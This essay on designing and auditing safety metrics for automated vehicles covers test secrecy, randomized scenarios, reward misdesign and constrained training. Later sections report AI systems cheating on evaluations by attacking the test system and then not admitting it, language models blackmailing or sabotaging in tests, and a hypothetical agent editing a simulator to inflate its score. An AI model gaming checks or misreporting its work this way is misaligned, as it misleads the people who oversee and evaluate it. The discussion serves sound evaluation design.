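Secrecy works best the first time a metric is used, because people can then infer the metric from the rewards it produces. Officials may also leak it, especially if they are judged by the results. A secret driving test would favour companies that hire former officials. Even a secret test needs a public purpose, because people cannot aim for a goal they do not know.

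Choosing the measure afterwards lets an evaluator ignore a result that somebody has obviously gamed, but it also lets the evaluator favour a friend or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests restricting the choice to parts of a list that everyone has seen. If a US safety standard allowed more freedom than that, compliance would depend on an official's judgement, which the 1972 court objected to.

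Randomisation removes most of that discretion. Its main drawback is perceived unfairness, because two equally good companies may get draws of different difficulty. Random weights also match the true goal less well than carefully chosen ones. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, recommends combining the methods by having the evaluator specify the random procedure in advance and carry it out at the end of the period. This prevents gaming beforehand and favouritism afterwards.

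### The case for open tests

Computer security specialists have long distrusted secrecy. Hiding how a system works does not remove its flaws, and designers who rely on concealment tend to feel safer than they are. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that concealment can make an attack harder. But publishing a design lets many people look for its weaknesses and lets other designers learn from what they find.

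Much of this also applies to official tests. If the EU had kept its driving cycle secret, the ICCT could still have measured emissions on the road, but it would have struggled to explain why they differed from the official values. Engineers might have pointed out before 2012 that crash tests left the outer edges of cars weak. A smaller company can check its own car against a public test before spending money on an application.

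The security tradition also separates what has to be public from what does not, a distinction that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the system. The cipher's users publish the method, keep only the key secret, and can change the key at any time. For a driving test, the method corresponds to the range of scenarios and the pass criteria, and the key corresponds to the cases drawn for one examination. An agency can publish the scenarios and criteria without revealing the cases, and can draw new cases for each examination.

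### Drawing the cases

Suppose NHTSA wanted to test whether cars stop for school buses. It would publish the test's purpose, which is to protect children who may cross near a bus, and the range of speed limits, numbers of lanes, directions of approach, light, weather, and positions of the bus and any children. It would also publish what counts as a pass in every combination of these conditions, such as stopping a set distance away and waiting until the bus's signals go off. A company could then generate as many practice cases as it liked.

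The agency would draw the test cases after the company had submitted a fixed version of its software. It could draw them by feeding a number that neither side controls, such as a lottery result, into a published program, so that anyone could check the draw later. A company that failed could ask for a repeat of the same case under the same conditions, which would preserve the repeatability that the 1972 court demanded.

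The number of cases depends on what the agency wants to detect. If a system fails in a share f of the range, its chance of passing n random cases is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

A system that fails in one situation out of 20 has about a 5 percent chance of passing 59 cases. For a system that fails in one out of 100, the test needs 299 cases to keep that chance at about 5 percent. A system that fails in one out of 10,000 would pass 59 cases 99.4 percent of the time. A company with a very reliable car can therefore have nearly the certainty Morrison wants without seeing the cases beforehand.

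A company that repeats a test can pass by luck, as with bias audits. The agency should therefore use new cases for each attempt, publish the number of attempts and require the company to explain what it changed between attempts.

An even draw can also miss the situations that matter most. If a child stepping out from behind the bus in the dark makes up 1 percent of the range, 59 cases will more likely than not include none. The agency can divide the range into groups by how much harm a failure would do, and draw a minimum number of cases from each. It could also test a few cases from just outside the range, without counting them towards the result, to see whether performance drops as sharply there as that of diesel exhaust treatment did in the cold.

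Running hundreds of cases is practical only in simulation. The agency would repeat a random selection on a track, since a simulator run by the company can be wrong in the company's favour. But the car's software may recognize a foam child and a parked bus with no traffic around as easily as a motionless steering wheel, so the agency should also examine recordings of the same software near real school buses. If the car stops for 99 percent of the buses on the track but 90 percent of those on the street, the agency should act on the street figure.

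## Testing a draft metric by training a system on it

Companies can train their systems on a published metric. While drafting the metric, a regulator can train its own system on it, see what the system learns to do, and amend the metric before any company has a reason to exploit it.

No regulator seems to have published a test of a draft metric that involved training a system on it. In the official reasons for its new report on hard braking, for example, California cites studies of human drivers, insurers' practice and companies' comments, but no trained system. But for years researchers have trained driving systems on scores, and their results give a fair idea of what a regulator would find.

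### The procedure

1. Write the metric as a program that takes a record of driving and returns the number a company would report. If two people code the rule separately and get different numbers, they have found an ambiguity.
2. Build or borrow a simulation, and add measures of harm that the metric does not contain, such as the speed of each impact, likely injuries to people outside the car, and minutes of blocked traffic. Use these measures only to judge the agents, never to train or choose them.
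3. Train several agents on the metric with increasing optimization pressure, through longer training, larger models or more versions to choose from. The objective also has to include progress along the route, because a parked car does very well on most safety metrics.
4. Plot the metric against the harm for every agent.
5. Where the metric improves and the harm does not, watch the simulated drives to find out how the agent did it.
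6. Amend the metric and train new agents from scratch.

If harm rises as soon as training starts, the regulator has probably chosen the wrong thing to count. If harm falls at first and rises later, as happened in about a fifth of the experiments by Karwowski and his colleagues, the metric may still work with a cap on the credit it gives.

Training a system to test a draft metric need not take much computing. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent on 500 million samples using one machine with eight graphics processors. Their agents receive the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. This greatly reduces the computing needed for training, and it is good enough for testing a metric that depends on how the car moves.

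### Checks that need no training

Some faults in a draft metric can be found without training a system on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on driving systems trained by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely. They devised eight checks for reward functions, which also apply to performance metrics. A metric that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning that it may have one.

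| Problem | Example | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards a way of driving instead of its result | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian | 13 of 19 publications |
| Ranks two drives in the wrong order | Prefers a crash halfway to staying parked | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Accepts too much risk | Approves of driving with very frequent crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Has a loophole that training can find | A car circles to collect the reward for progress again and again | No catastrophic cases |
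| Leaves out an outcome | Ignores passengers, so the ride is jerky | Not counted |
| Counts an outcome twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Came from trial and error | Designers adjusted the weights until one agent drove well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Has an incomplete description | Does not specify when a run ends | 9 of 10 |

To check how the nine reward functions ranked outcomes, Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions gave the crashing car a higher total reward. A regulator can run the same check on a draft metric by hand.

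The check on risk is more demanding. It asks how likely a successful trip must be before the reward function favours setting out over staying parked. The two options are equally good at the probability p for which

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward. From p, Knox and colleagues worked out how many kilometres per crash each function would accept. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would approve of a system that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.)

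The penalty for a crash must be very large for the reward function to favour only safe driving. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a completed trip adds S and a crash subtracts K. The function then favours driving over parking whenever the car completes more than K/S trips per crash. The human drivers in the IIHS study had about one crash per 400,000 kilometres, or one per 40,000 trips of 10 kilometres. K would therefore have to be about 40,000 times S for the function to favour parking unless the car could drive at least that safely.

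Researchers have a good reason to set the penalty lower. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash cancels the reward from 40,000 trips, it learns never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty to its full value as the agent improves. Their findings show that a reward that works in training can be a terrible measure of acceptable risk, not that the researchers were careless about safety. A regulator should not copy such a reward into a rule without doing this calculation.

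Official metrics have the opposite weakness of covering very little. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving, including legality, fuel use, passengers' experience and effects on other people. Miles per disengagement and miles per collision each cover only two of these, distance and one undesirable event. Distance is also harder to score than it seems. If the metric is the average share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues prefer the one that cancels.

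### How driving benchmarks keep score

Research benchmarks cover more outcomes than official metrics do. A widely used one, *NAVSIM* (2024), tests driving systems on short recorded scenes. The system sees the scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along it. The simulator then computes

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it, for example by driving onto the pavement. If either is 0, the score for the whole scene is 0. EP measures progress, TTC is 1 if the time to collision never drops below a threshold, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

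This passes the parked-car check. In a scene that starts at a standstill with a clear road ahead, a car that stays put loses points only for making no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58, while a car that crashes scores 0.

The score does badly on the check on risk, though. A perfect drive scores 1, so moving off scores higher on average than staying put as long as the chance of a crash within those four seconds is below 42 percent. The score also tolerates too many crashes when it compares two systems that otherwise drive well. A system that never crashes and has an EP of 0.80 averages 0.917. If it drove more aggressively and raised its EP to just over 0.82, it could crash in one scene out of 100, or about once every seven minutes, and keep the same average. A crash multiplies the score for its own scene by zero, but once the scenes are averaged, small gains in EP in the other scenes can make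 up for it. Anyone who adopts such a score should set a separate limit on collisions.

NAVSIM also leaves out some consequences by design. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the car stops where the human driver kept going, the vehicle behind may drive into it, so the benchmark ignores certain collisions that are not the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. This is fair to the system, but it also means that stopping abruptly in front of a lorry lowers only the car's progress score. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that hitting a static object carries a smaller penalty than hitting another road user. The system also makes only one decision in each simulation, so according to *S2Planner* (2026), the score does not measure how it drives over longer periods among people who react to it.

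An extended version of the score adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), it does not penalize the system for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene. The exemption makes sense when a driver crosses a line to get around a parked van, but it also covers drivers who crossed the line out of impatience, and a system trained on the score gets no signal to do better than they did.

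### What happened when researchers trained on the scores

The NAVSIM score was originally part of the Predictive Driver Model, a driving planner with hand-written rules. The planner simulates several possible paths, scores each with this formula and follows the best one. It was among the strongest planners on nuPlan, the older benchmark whose recordings supply NAVSIM's scenes. Choosing paths by a reasonably complete score can evidently produce good driving, at least on a benchmark that measures similar things.

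Learned systems have done well with simple scores too. Earlier researchers often built rewards by adding many terms, such as progress, lane position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm failed to optimize a popular reward of this kind when they used more data in each training step. They replaced it with what is essentially the share of the route completed, which infractions reduce or cut short. With that reward, more data per step helped. The agent beat others with more complex rewards by a wide margin in the CARLA simulator and became the best learned planner on nuPlan. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a metric, because a plain measure of results was both easier to understand and better to train on than a sum of terms meant to encourage good driving.

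A sound metric can still be hard to learn from. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used the extended NAVSIM score directly as a reward and found that training could become unstable. The learning algorithm makes several attempts at the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt breaks a rule, they all score zero, so the scores don't distinguish a car that clipped the kerb from one that drove into oncoming traffic. The paper proposes making the safety rules separate constraints instead of multiplying them into a single score. A regulator could then also state how many violations are tolerable, which is not visible in the combined score. Jaeger and colleagues did not have this problem with a similar objective, perhaps because their agents trained on hundreds of millions of samples.

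Researchers differ in how they check the result. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the NAVSIM score both to construct the reward and to evaluate the trained system, so a high score shows that the training worked but little about faults in the score itself. *Driving on Registers* trains with the score's standard weights, then tests the system, without retraining, on a different benchmark that measures how much of the road it completes. *DriveReward* (2026) comes closest to what a regulator would need. It trains the same driving model with the NAVSIM score alone and with the score plus extra terms, then compares the results on another benchmark by success rate, efficiency and comfort. A regulator could use a proposed amendment in place of the extra terms to see whether it helps.

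### Hard braking in California

California's new hard-braking report is a good metric to test this way. Under section 227.66 of the California DMV's testing rules, a company must report each time its automated driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s. The requirement applies only on public roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. For comparison, a car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s².

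The evidence behind the threshold came from human drivers, not from systems trained to avoid hard braking. In its reasons for the April 2025 draft, the California DMV cited a review in which thresholds for hard braking clustered around 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s², and an analysis in which a threshold of 0.47 g best identified problem drivers. It also cited an insurer's finding that people who brake hard more often have more accidents.

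The draft rule on reporting braking events applied to all public roads. The California DMV later limited it to faster roads and changed the threshold, because the draft might have captured many "benign safety maneuvers" and misled the public. The rule sets no pass mark, but companies still have a reason to report fewer events than their competitors, since they must include a year of braking events when they apply to deploy their cars, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

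### Turning the rule into code

A programmer would soon have to ask whether the braking must stay above 5 m/s² for the entire half second or only average more than that. Suppose a car brakes at 9 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, eases off to 4.9 for 0.1 seconds, and repeats. It averages about 8.2 m/s² and stops from 50 km/h in about 12 metres, but it never stays above 5 m/s² for a full half second. If the rule requires continuous braking above the threshold, the company would not have to report this emergency stop. For each event it reports, the company already has to give the highest braking rate averaged over half a second, so the simplest amendment is to apply the threshold to that average.

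The programmer would also notice that the rule covers only braking by the automated system, so the company has no braking event to report when a safety driver brakes hard. This gives safety drivers a reason to step in early, which is a better incentive than the disengagement count's, which encouraged them to wait. But an agent that trains with a simulated safety driver could learn to leave the hard braking to the human. The draft needs a second column for hard stops by the driver.

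### Training on the braking count alone

Suppose an agent's objective rewards progress and penalizes only reportable braking. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in

v² / 2a.

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at exactly 5 m/s² stops in 19.3 metres without triggering a reportable event. If an obstacle is only 15 metres away, the car can stop in 12.1 metres by braking at 8 m/s², but that counts as an event. If it brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it hits the obstacle at 24 km/h.

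A trained agent would probably leave a small margin below the threshold, since a bump in the road could push the measured rate over 5. At 4.8 m/s², a car that could have stopped in 19.3 metres is still moving at 10 km/h when it gets there. The agent accepts that impact because its objective contains no reason to avoid it. In fact, it has no reason to brake at all unless a crash ends the run. Its braking record would be perfect, and the California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has no field for whether a collision followed. (Companies report crashes separately, and officials could match the two reports by vehicle and time.)

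### Adding collisions

No sensible developer would train a car without penalizing collisions. Once the objective includes both, the result depends on their relative cost, because the car often has to decide before it knows what it has seen. The object ahead may be a child or a plastic bag. An agent that minimizes the expected penalty brakes hard only when

chance that the obstacle is real > cost of a braking report / cost of a collision.

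A hypothetical fleet detects 1,000 apparent obstacles in a year that are too close for gentle braking. In 900 cases, the system correctly judges that the obstacle has a 0.1 percent chance of being real. The chance is 20 percent in another 80 cases and 95 percent in the remaining 20. Hard braking always prevents a collision with the obstacle, but one time in 200, another vehicle hits the car from behind. As in NAVSIM, the agent receives no penalty for those rear-end collisions, but the regulator counts them as harm.

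| Cost of a report compared with a collision | Braking reports | Obstacles hit | Hit from behind | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 16.9 | 0.1 | 17 |
| The same | 0 | 35.9 | 0 | 35.9 |

The number of braking reports falls from row to row, while collisions first fall by nearly three-quarters and then rise to seven times their original number. With a light penalty, the agent stops braking for plastic bags, which makes everybody safer. With a heavy penalty, it also stops braking for objects that have a one-in-five chance of being real. A regulator who saw only the braking reports would think the last fleet was the best.

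This supports using the count as a mild incentive and stopping well before it reaches zero. It also suggests looking at the needless events separately. Companies already have to state what object triggered the braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. They also report the object's distance r and the closing speed c at that moment, so an official can calculate the braking required, c² / 2r. A car closing at 50 km/h on something 15 metres away needed to brake at 6.4 m/s², so a hard stop was justified. At 60 metres it needed only 1.6 m/s², and the official could ask why it braked so hard. This calculation does not work when the vehicle ahead has only just begun to brake, because the closing speed is still close to zero.

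### Adding following distance

Sometimes a car has to brake hard only because it was too close to the vehicle ahead. Suppose an automated car is following another vehicle, both travelling at 50 km/h. The vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, and the automated car takes half a second to react.

| What training penalizes | Gap | Braking | Result | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable braking | 10 m | 5 m/s² | Hits the vehicle ahead at 23 km/h | 0 |
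| Reportable braking and collisions | 10 m | 8 m/s² | Stops with 3 m to spare | 1 |
| Reportable braking, collisions and gaps under 15 m | 15 m | 5 m/s² | Stops with 0.8 m to spare | 0 |

A car that crashes without braking and a car that keeps its distance both record zero braking events. Measuring collisions and following distance would distinguish them.

The agent could discover the longer gap without a penalty for following closely, since the longer gap avoids both the collision and the report. But the vehicle ahead seldom brakes this hard, so the agent learns faster with the penalty. However, a penalty for short gaps fails the first of Knox's checks, because it scores how the agent drives instead of the result. Fifteen metres is far too close on a freeway and needlessly long in a queue, so a gap measured in seconds would be better. If the penalty were weighted too heavily, the agent would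 hang back and let other cars keep cutting in. These are good reasons for developers to use following distance in training and for the regulator to keep it as a measure for checking the outcome, without writing a particular gap into the rule.

Keeping a distance from the vehicle in front does not help when someone steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead. The car has to brake hard unless it was already driving slowly enough. At 44 km/h, it can stop in 15 metres without braking harder than 5 m/s². An agent that learned to slow down beside parked cars would have fewer braking events and fewer collisions, which is what the department would want. The simulation therefore needs plenty of hidden pedestrians, and the regulator has to check whether agents respond to them by slowing down earlier or by braking too little.

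The restriction to faster roads helps here. Children are more likely to run out on residential streets, and many of those have limits below 35 mph, so the count gives a company no reason to discourage hard braking there. However, the department also will not learn about needless braking on those streets.

### What the exercise can miss

A simulator can contain loopholes that the road does not. Real brakes take time to build up and release pressure, so a car might be unable to brake in the rapid pulses described above, even if a simulator with instant brakes allows them. A simulator can also leave out problems that exist on the road, which is more dangerous. If the simulated road is always dry, training an agent there will not reveal that braking late is worse in the rain. A regulator can deal with the first kind of error by trying the agent's trick on a test track, but it needs people who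 know the roads to list what the simulation lacks.

Agents that are given exact positions will also fail to find any way of gaming the metric that involves perception. For example, a developer could reduce hard braking by making the software slower to act on uncertain detections, but an agent that is given every object's position has no detection step to slow down.

An agent that finds no loophole in a draft metric may be too weak to find one. When Jaeger and colleagues' learning algorithm failed on the complicated reward, the training was at fault, but a regulator who saw only the poor score might have concluded that the metric was hard to exploit. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers tune a reward on short runs and then train the final system for longer, under conditions in which nobody has examined the reward. Regulators could make the same mistake, since companies will train larger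 models for longer than any agency can. One remedy is to publish the metric as working code during the comment period and invite companies and university groups to train on it. Companies may keep the best loopholes to themselves, but their competitors and critics have good reason to point them out.

Even a very strong agent controls only the car, whereas a company also controls where the car drives and what goes into the report. The company could test on streets with a 30 mph limit, where no braking event counts. The monthly mileage reports would not reveal this, because they list each vehicle's miles but not the roads' speed limits. The company could also interpret "half a second" in its own favour. An agent will not find either strategy unless the simulation includes the choice of roads and the reporting.

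## Deciding what developers may train on

After testing a draft metric, a regulator still has to decide what role it should play in development. Companies can train a system to improve the metric as much as possible, or train it for another objective while keeping the metric within a limit. The regulator can also make the metric a condition for release, or try to keep it out of development and use it to check the finished system.

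| Use of the metric | Gain from improving it further | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Every improvement counts | Training continues after the metric has stopped tracking the goal |
| Limit on another objective | None once the system is within the limit | The system meets the limit in the cheapest way |
| Condition for release | None after a pass | Developers test versions until one passes |
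| Held-out measure | None in training | Developers learn enough about the measure to tune to it |

A regulator can rarely see a company's training objective, and a company that knows a metric's formula can always train on that metric. But the regulator controls the consequences of a good score and who can access the test cases.

### Training under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a system a reward to maximize and a separate cost to keep down. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

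maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the system's policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. A robotaxi might be rewarded for short trips, and its cost might be the number of hard stops the company must report to California.

The usual way to enforce the limit is to put a price on the cost. The algorithm trains the system to maximize

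J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price and can't fall below zero. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises as long as the system exceeds the limit and falls when the system is below it. At a price of zero, the system ignores the cost. The penalty for hiring models described earlier had a fixed λ, whereas this one keeps rising until the system complies.

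Suppose a fleet makes 30 reportable hard stops per 10,000 miles, and the limit is 10. The system can avoid hard stops in three ways, which add different amounts of driving time:

| Way to avoid a hard stop | Time added per stop avoided | Stops it could avoid | Avoided under the limit | Avoided if the count is the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake just below the reporting threshold | Almost none | 12 | 12 | 12 |
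| Slow down earlier | 4 minutes | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Take a detour around difficult junctions | 15 minutes | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Under the limit, the penalty λ rises until it settles at about four minutes per hard stop. The system never takes the detours, because each would add 15 minutes to avoid a four-minute penalty. If the objective were the number of hard stops, the system would take every detour to get from a few to none. The limit therefore removes the reward for pushing the metric too far.

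But under the limit, the system avoids 20 stops, 12 of them by braking too gently, which can cause a collision. The algorithm always starts with the method that gives up the least of the task, whether or not it makes anyone safer. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the power that underwater vehicles use, treats this as an advantage. It is one for a power budget, because any way of using less power will do, but a regulator using a safety metric has to rule out harmful ways of complying, in this case with a second limit on collisions.

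The final value of λ would be useful to a regulator. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a high value means the system gives up a lot of reward to reduce the constrained cost. A value near zero means the system gives up almost no reward to meet the limit. In that case, either the system was already good enough or it has found a way to game the metric, and an official could ask the company which.

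### What a limit guarantees

Each update raises λ by at least η times the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit. After K rounds, it follows that

average excess ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / (η × K).

If λ rose from 0 to 4 over 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.01, the fleet averaged at most 0.04 hard stops above the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar bound for its own method. The long-run average cost meets the limit if λ grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

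A limit on an average allows large differences between districts, though. A fleet with 18 hard stops per 10,000 miles in one district and 2 in another meets a limit of 10 if it drives equally far in both. The bound also covers all the versions that existed during training, not the one the company releases, and it doesn't limit how many individual trips go wrong. A regulator who cares about each district has to set a limit for each, and someone has to measure the finished system again. The system also needs a safety margin, as does a hiring model trained to a ratio of 0.8.

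The method can also fail completely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* constructs a case in which the system's cost predictor does not register an unsafe action. The measured cost stays too high and λ rises forever, but the system never learns which action to avoid. The developer can see that something is wrong from the rising λ, but would get no such warning if the metric itself left out the harm, because λ would settle normally.

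A developer who already knows how a metric can be gamed can penalize those behaviors directly. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot to maximize a sensor's count of the squares in a small grid that did not look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor counted both as clean. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and put nothing in the bin. Osei then penalized covering dirt and ending the run while still holding dirt. The robot scored 23 again, but it put two of the four piles of dirt in the bin.

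In this tiny world, the rise in the sensor's count equals the dirt in the bin plus the number of tricks, so a hard cap on tricks would guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given score. No road-safety metric can be broken down this way, because nobody can list every trick in advance. The penalty was also not enough on its own. The robot learned from demonstrations of cleaning without tricks as well, and when the software accidentally overwrote them in an earlier version, its performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty.

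### Training toward a test

If a metric is a condition for release, developers will train on cases that resemble the test. The best direct evidence of the effect of this comes from language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its model Claude Sonnet 4. The test placed the model in fictional situations where it worked on its own towards some goal and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did such things 22 percent of the time.

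The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar situations, kept about 10,000 examples in which the model had behaved well, and trained it on those. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the model's responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. The researchers then tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

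| Training examples | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the test. But Anthropic also ran automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, and the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues call training toward the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

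Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the test, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

The advice data's score of about 1 percent may be slightly flattering, because the researchers compared many versions of the data on the same test. This makes the audit result more important. Breadth was also not enough by itself. When the researchers left out a step in which the model rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19 percent.

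Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular trick by users. By the same reasoning, a company that trains on hundreds of varied school-bus scenes is doing what regulators want from a school-bus rule. But the car's performance on those scenes may not reflect how it behaves around children in general. To judge that, officials need other scenes that the company did not train on.

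### Systems that cheat on the test

Even if no developer has tuned a model to a test, the test can give a wrong result if the model finds a way around it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives language models hacking tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke those rules without being prompted to, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the system that ran the test. The share of runs with such an attempt ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

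These figures count attempts to cheat, and AISI reviews its records by hand so that successful cheating does not inflate its published results. The figures are minimums, because AISI used another AI model to find the attempts and it may have missed some. In one case, a setup error made a task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

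The best figures on successful cheating come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records and found that cheating had produced a correct answer in at least 0.1 to 0.3 percent of runs on two public benchmarks. The share was 4.8 percent on an internal benchmark where models must exploit a particular security flaw. Models there had crashed the target server with a flood of requests, which the scoring program counted as success. Cheating at that rate could lift a model over a pass mark it would otherwise miss by a few points.

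Asking the model does not solve the problem. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit what they had done, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly and reviewing the records of what models did, with AI tools to help.

A company may use AI agents to write and test its driving software, and an agent told to raise a simulated safety score could edit the simulator instead of improving the software. An official who receives a score from a company's own simulator should therefore ask for the records of the simulated tests and rerun a sample of them.

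### Can a measure stay held out?

A held-out measure is useful because nobody has used it to build or choose the system. Keeping it held out is hard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes indicators that developers can use to stop training before quality starts to fall. That is a good use of a measure, but once developers have used it to choose which version to keep, they need a different measure to check the result.

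Exact scores reveal information about a secret test's answers, even if developers see nothing else. Suppose an agency holds 1,000 secret recordings, asks developers whether each one contains a hazard, and publishes every developer's exact score. A developer with no hazard detector could submit 100 sets of random answers, flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50 percent, and then take the majority answer for each recording. The combined answers would be right on about 60 percent of the secret recordings but only 50 percent of new ones.

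Limiting the number of attempts is the simplest defence. NIST also tests face recognition software, which it runs itself, and developers may submit an algorithm only once every four months. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this is partly "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". At that rate, the 100 random submissions would take 33 years. The agency could reveal even less about the test data by publishing only a pass or a fail. Either limit has to cover all of a company's subsidiaries and suppliers together, or the company can enter under several names.

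Safety agencies can't always keep their test cases held out, a problem that face recognition tests mostly don't have. If an agency discovers that a car drives past a stopped school bus in heavy rain, it has to disclose the danger, and a company that knows of the danger has a duty to fix it. The engineers will need the recording to find the cause. They will then add it to the training data or at least check later versions against it, so the case is no longer held out.

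How the agency replaces the failed cases it gives to a company matters a great deal. Suppose a car fails in 5 percent of all school-bus situations, and therefore in 15 of a test's 300 cases. The company receives those 15 cases and fixes only them.

| Next test | Expected failures | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 300 cases | 0 | 0% |
| The 285 cases it passed and 15 new ones | About 1 | 0.25% |
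| 300 new cases | About 15 | 5% |

The second option is nearly as misleading as the first, because the agency keeps exactly the cases that this car can handle. (The table assumes that the car does the same thing each time.) Only a completely new set shows whether the company fixed the fault or just the 15 cases. The agency can draw new cases at random from a published range, as it would for any varied test. It can also give the old cases to every company as training material, since they are no longer useful as a check.

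A company's own test team can keep held-out test cases from its engineers, but both groups report to managers who want to release the product. It is better for a separate body to hold the cases, provided that it doesn't also sell advice on how to pass. If a company appeals against a refusal, it will need to see the cases it failed, and the body can disclose those and stop using them.

Some measures don't need to be withheld from training. A company that studies each injury crash and trains its cars to avoid another is doing what the public wants, and regulators should not stop it. The case for withholding a measure is strongest for proxies, simulated tests and samples, where a system can score better without driving more safely on the road.

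### Several measures at once

When one metric is easy to game, drafters often add others and combine them into a single weighted score, which is also easy to game. Suppose a fleet's score is ten times its injury crashes plus its immobilizations, and lower is better. A fleet with 10 injury crashes and 100 immobilizations scores 200. A fleet with 14 injury crashes and 40 immobilizations scores 180, which is better despite the four additional injury crashes. A system trained on this score would learn to keep moving when it should stop, as long as that prevents more than ten immobilizations for each extra injury crash.

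A weighted sum is fine if the regulator would accept ten immobilizations to prevent one injury crash, whatever the totals. Separate limits rule out this trade. With limits of 10 injury crashes and 100 immobilizations, the second fleet fails on injury crashes, however few immobilizations it causes.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the choice between weights and limits in a small language model that continued conversations. They trained it on two measures of how closely its reply matched a person's, one for wording and one for intent, such as whether both replies asked a question. They judged quality by an average of several other measures.

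When Moskovitz and colleagues maximized either measure alone, quality rose and then fell. The best stopping point for each measure changed when they maximized both, because the two were correlated. Fixed weights work poorly here because the best weights depend on how long training lasts and each measure stops being useful at a different point. The researchers therefore limited each measure to the value at which quality began to fall, and used multipliers to adjust the weights during training. They report that this improved quality. However, they used the quality score to find those values, so it was no longer a held-out test.

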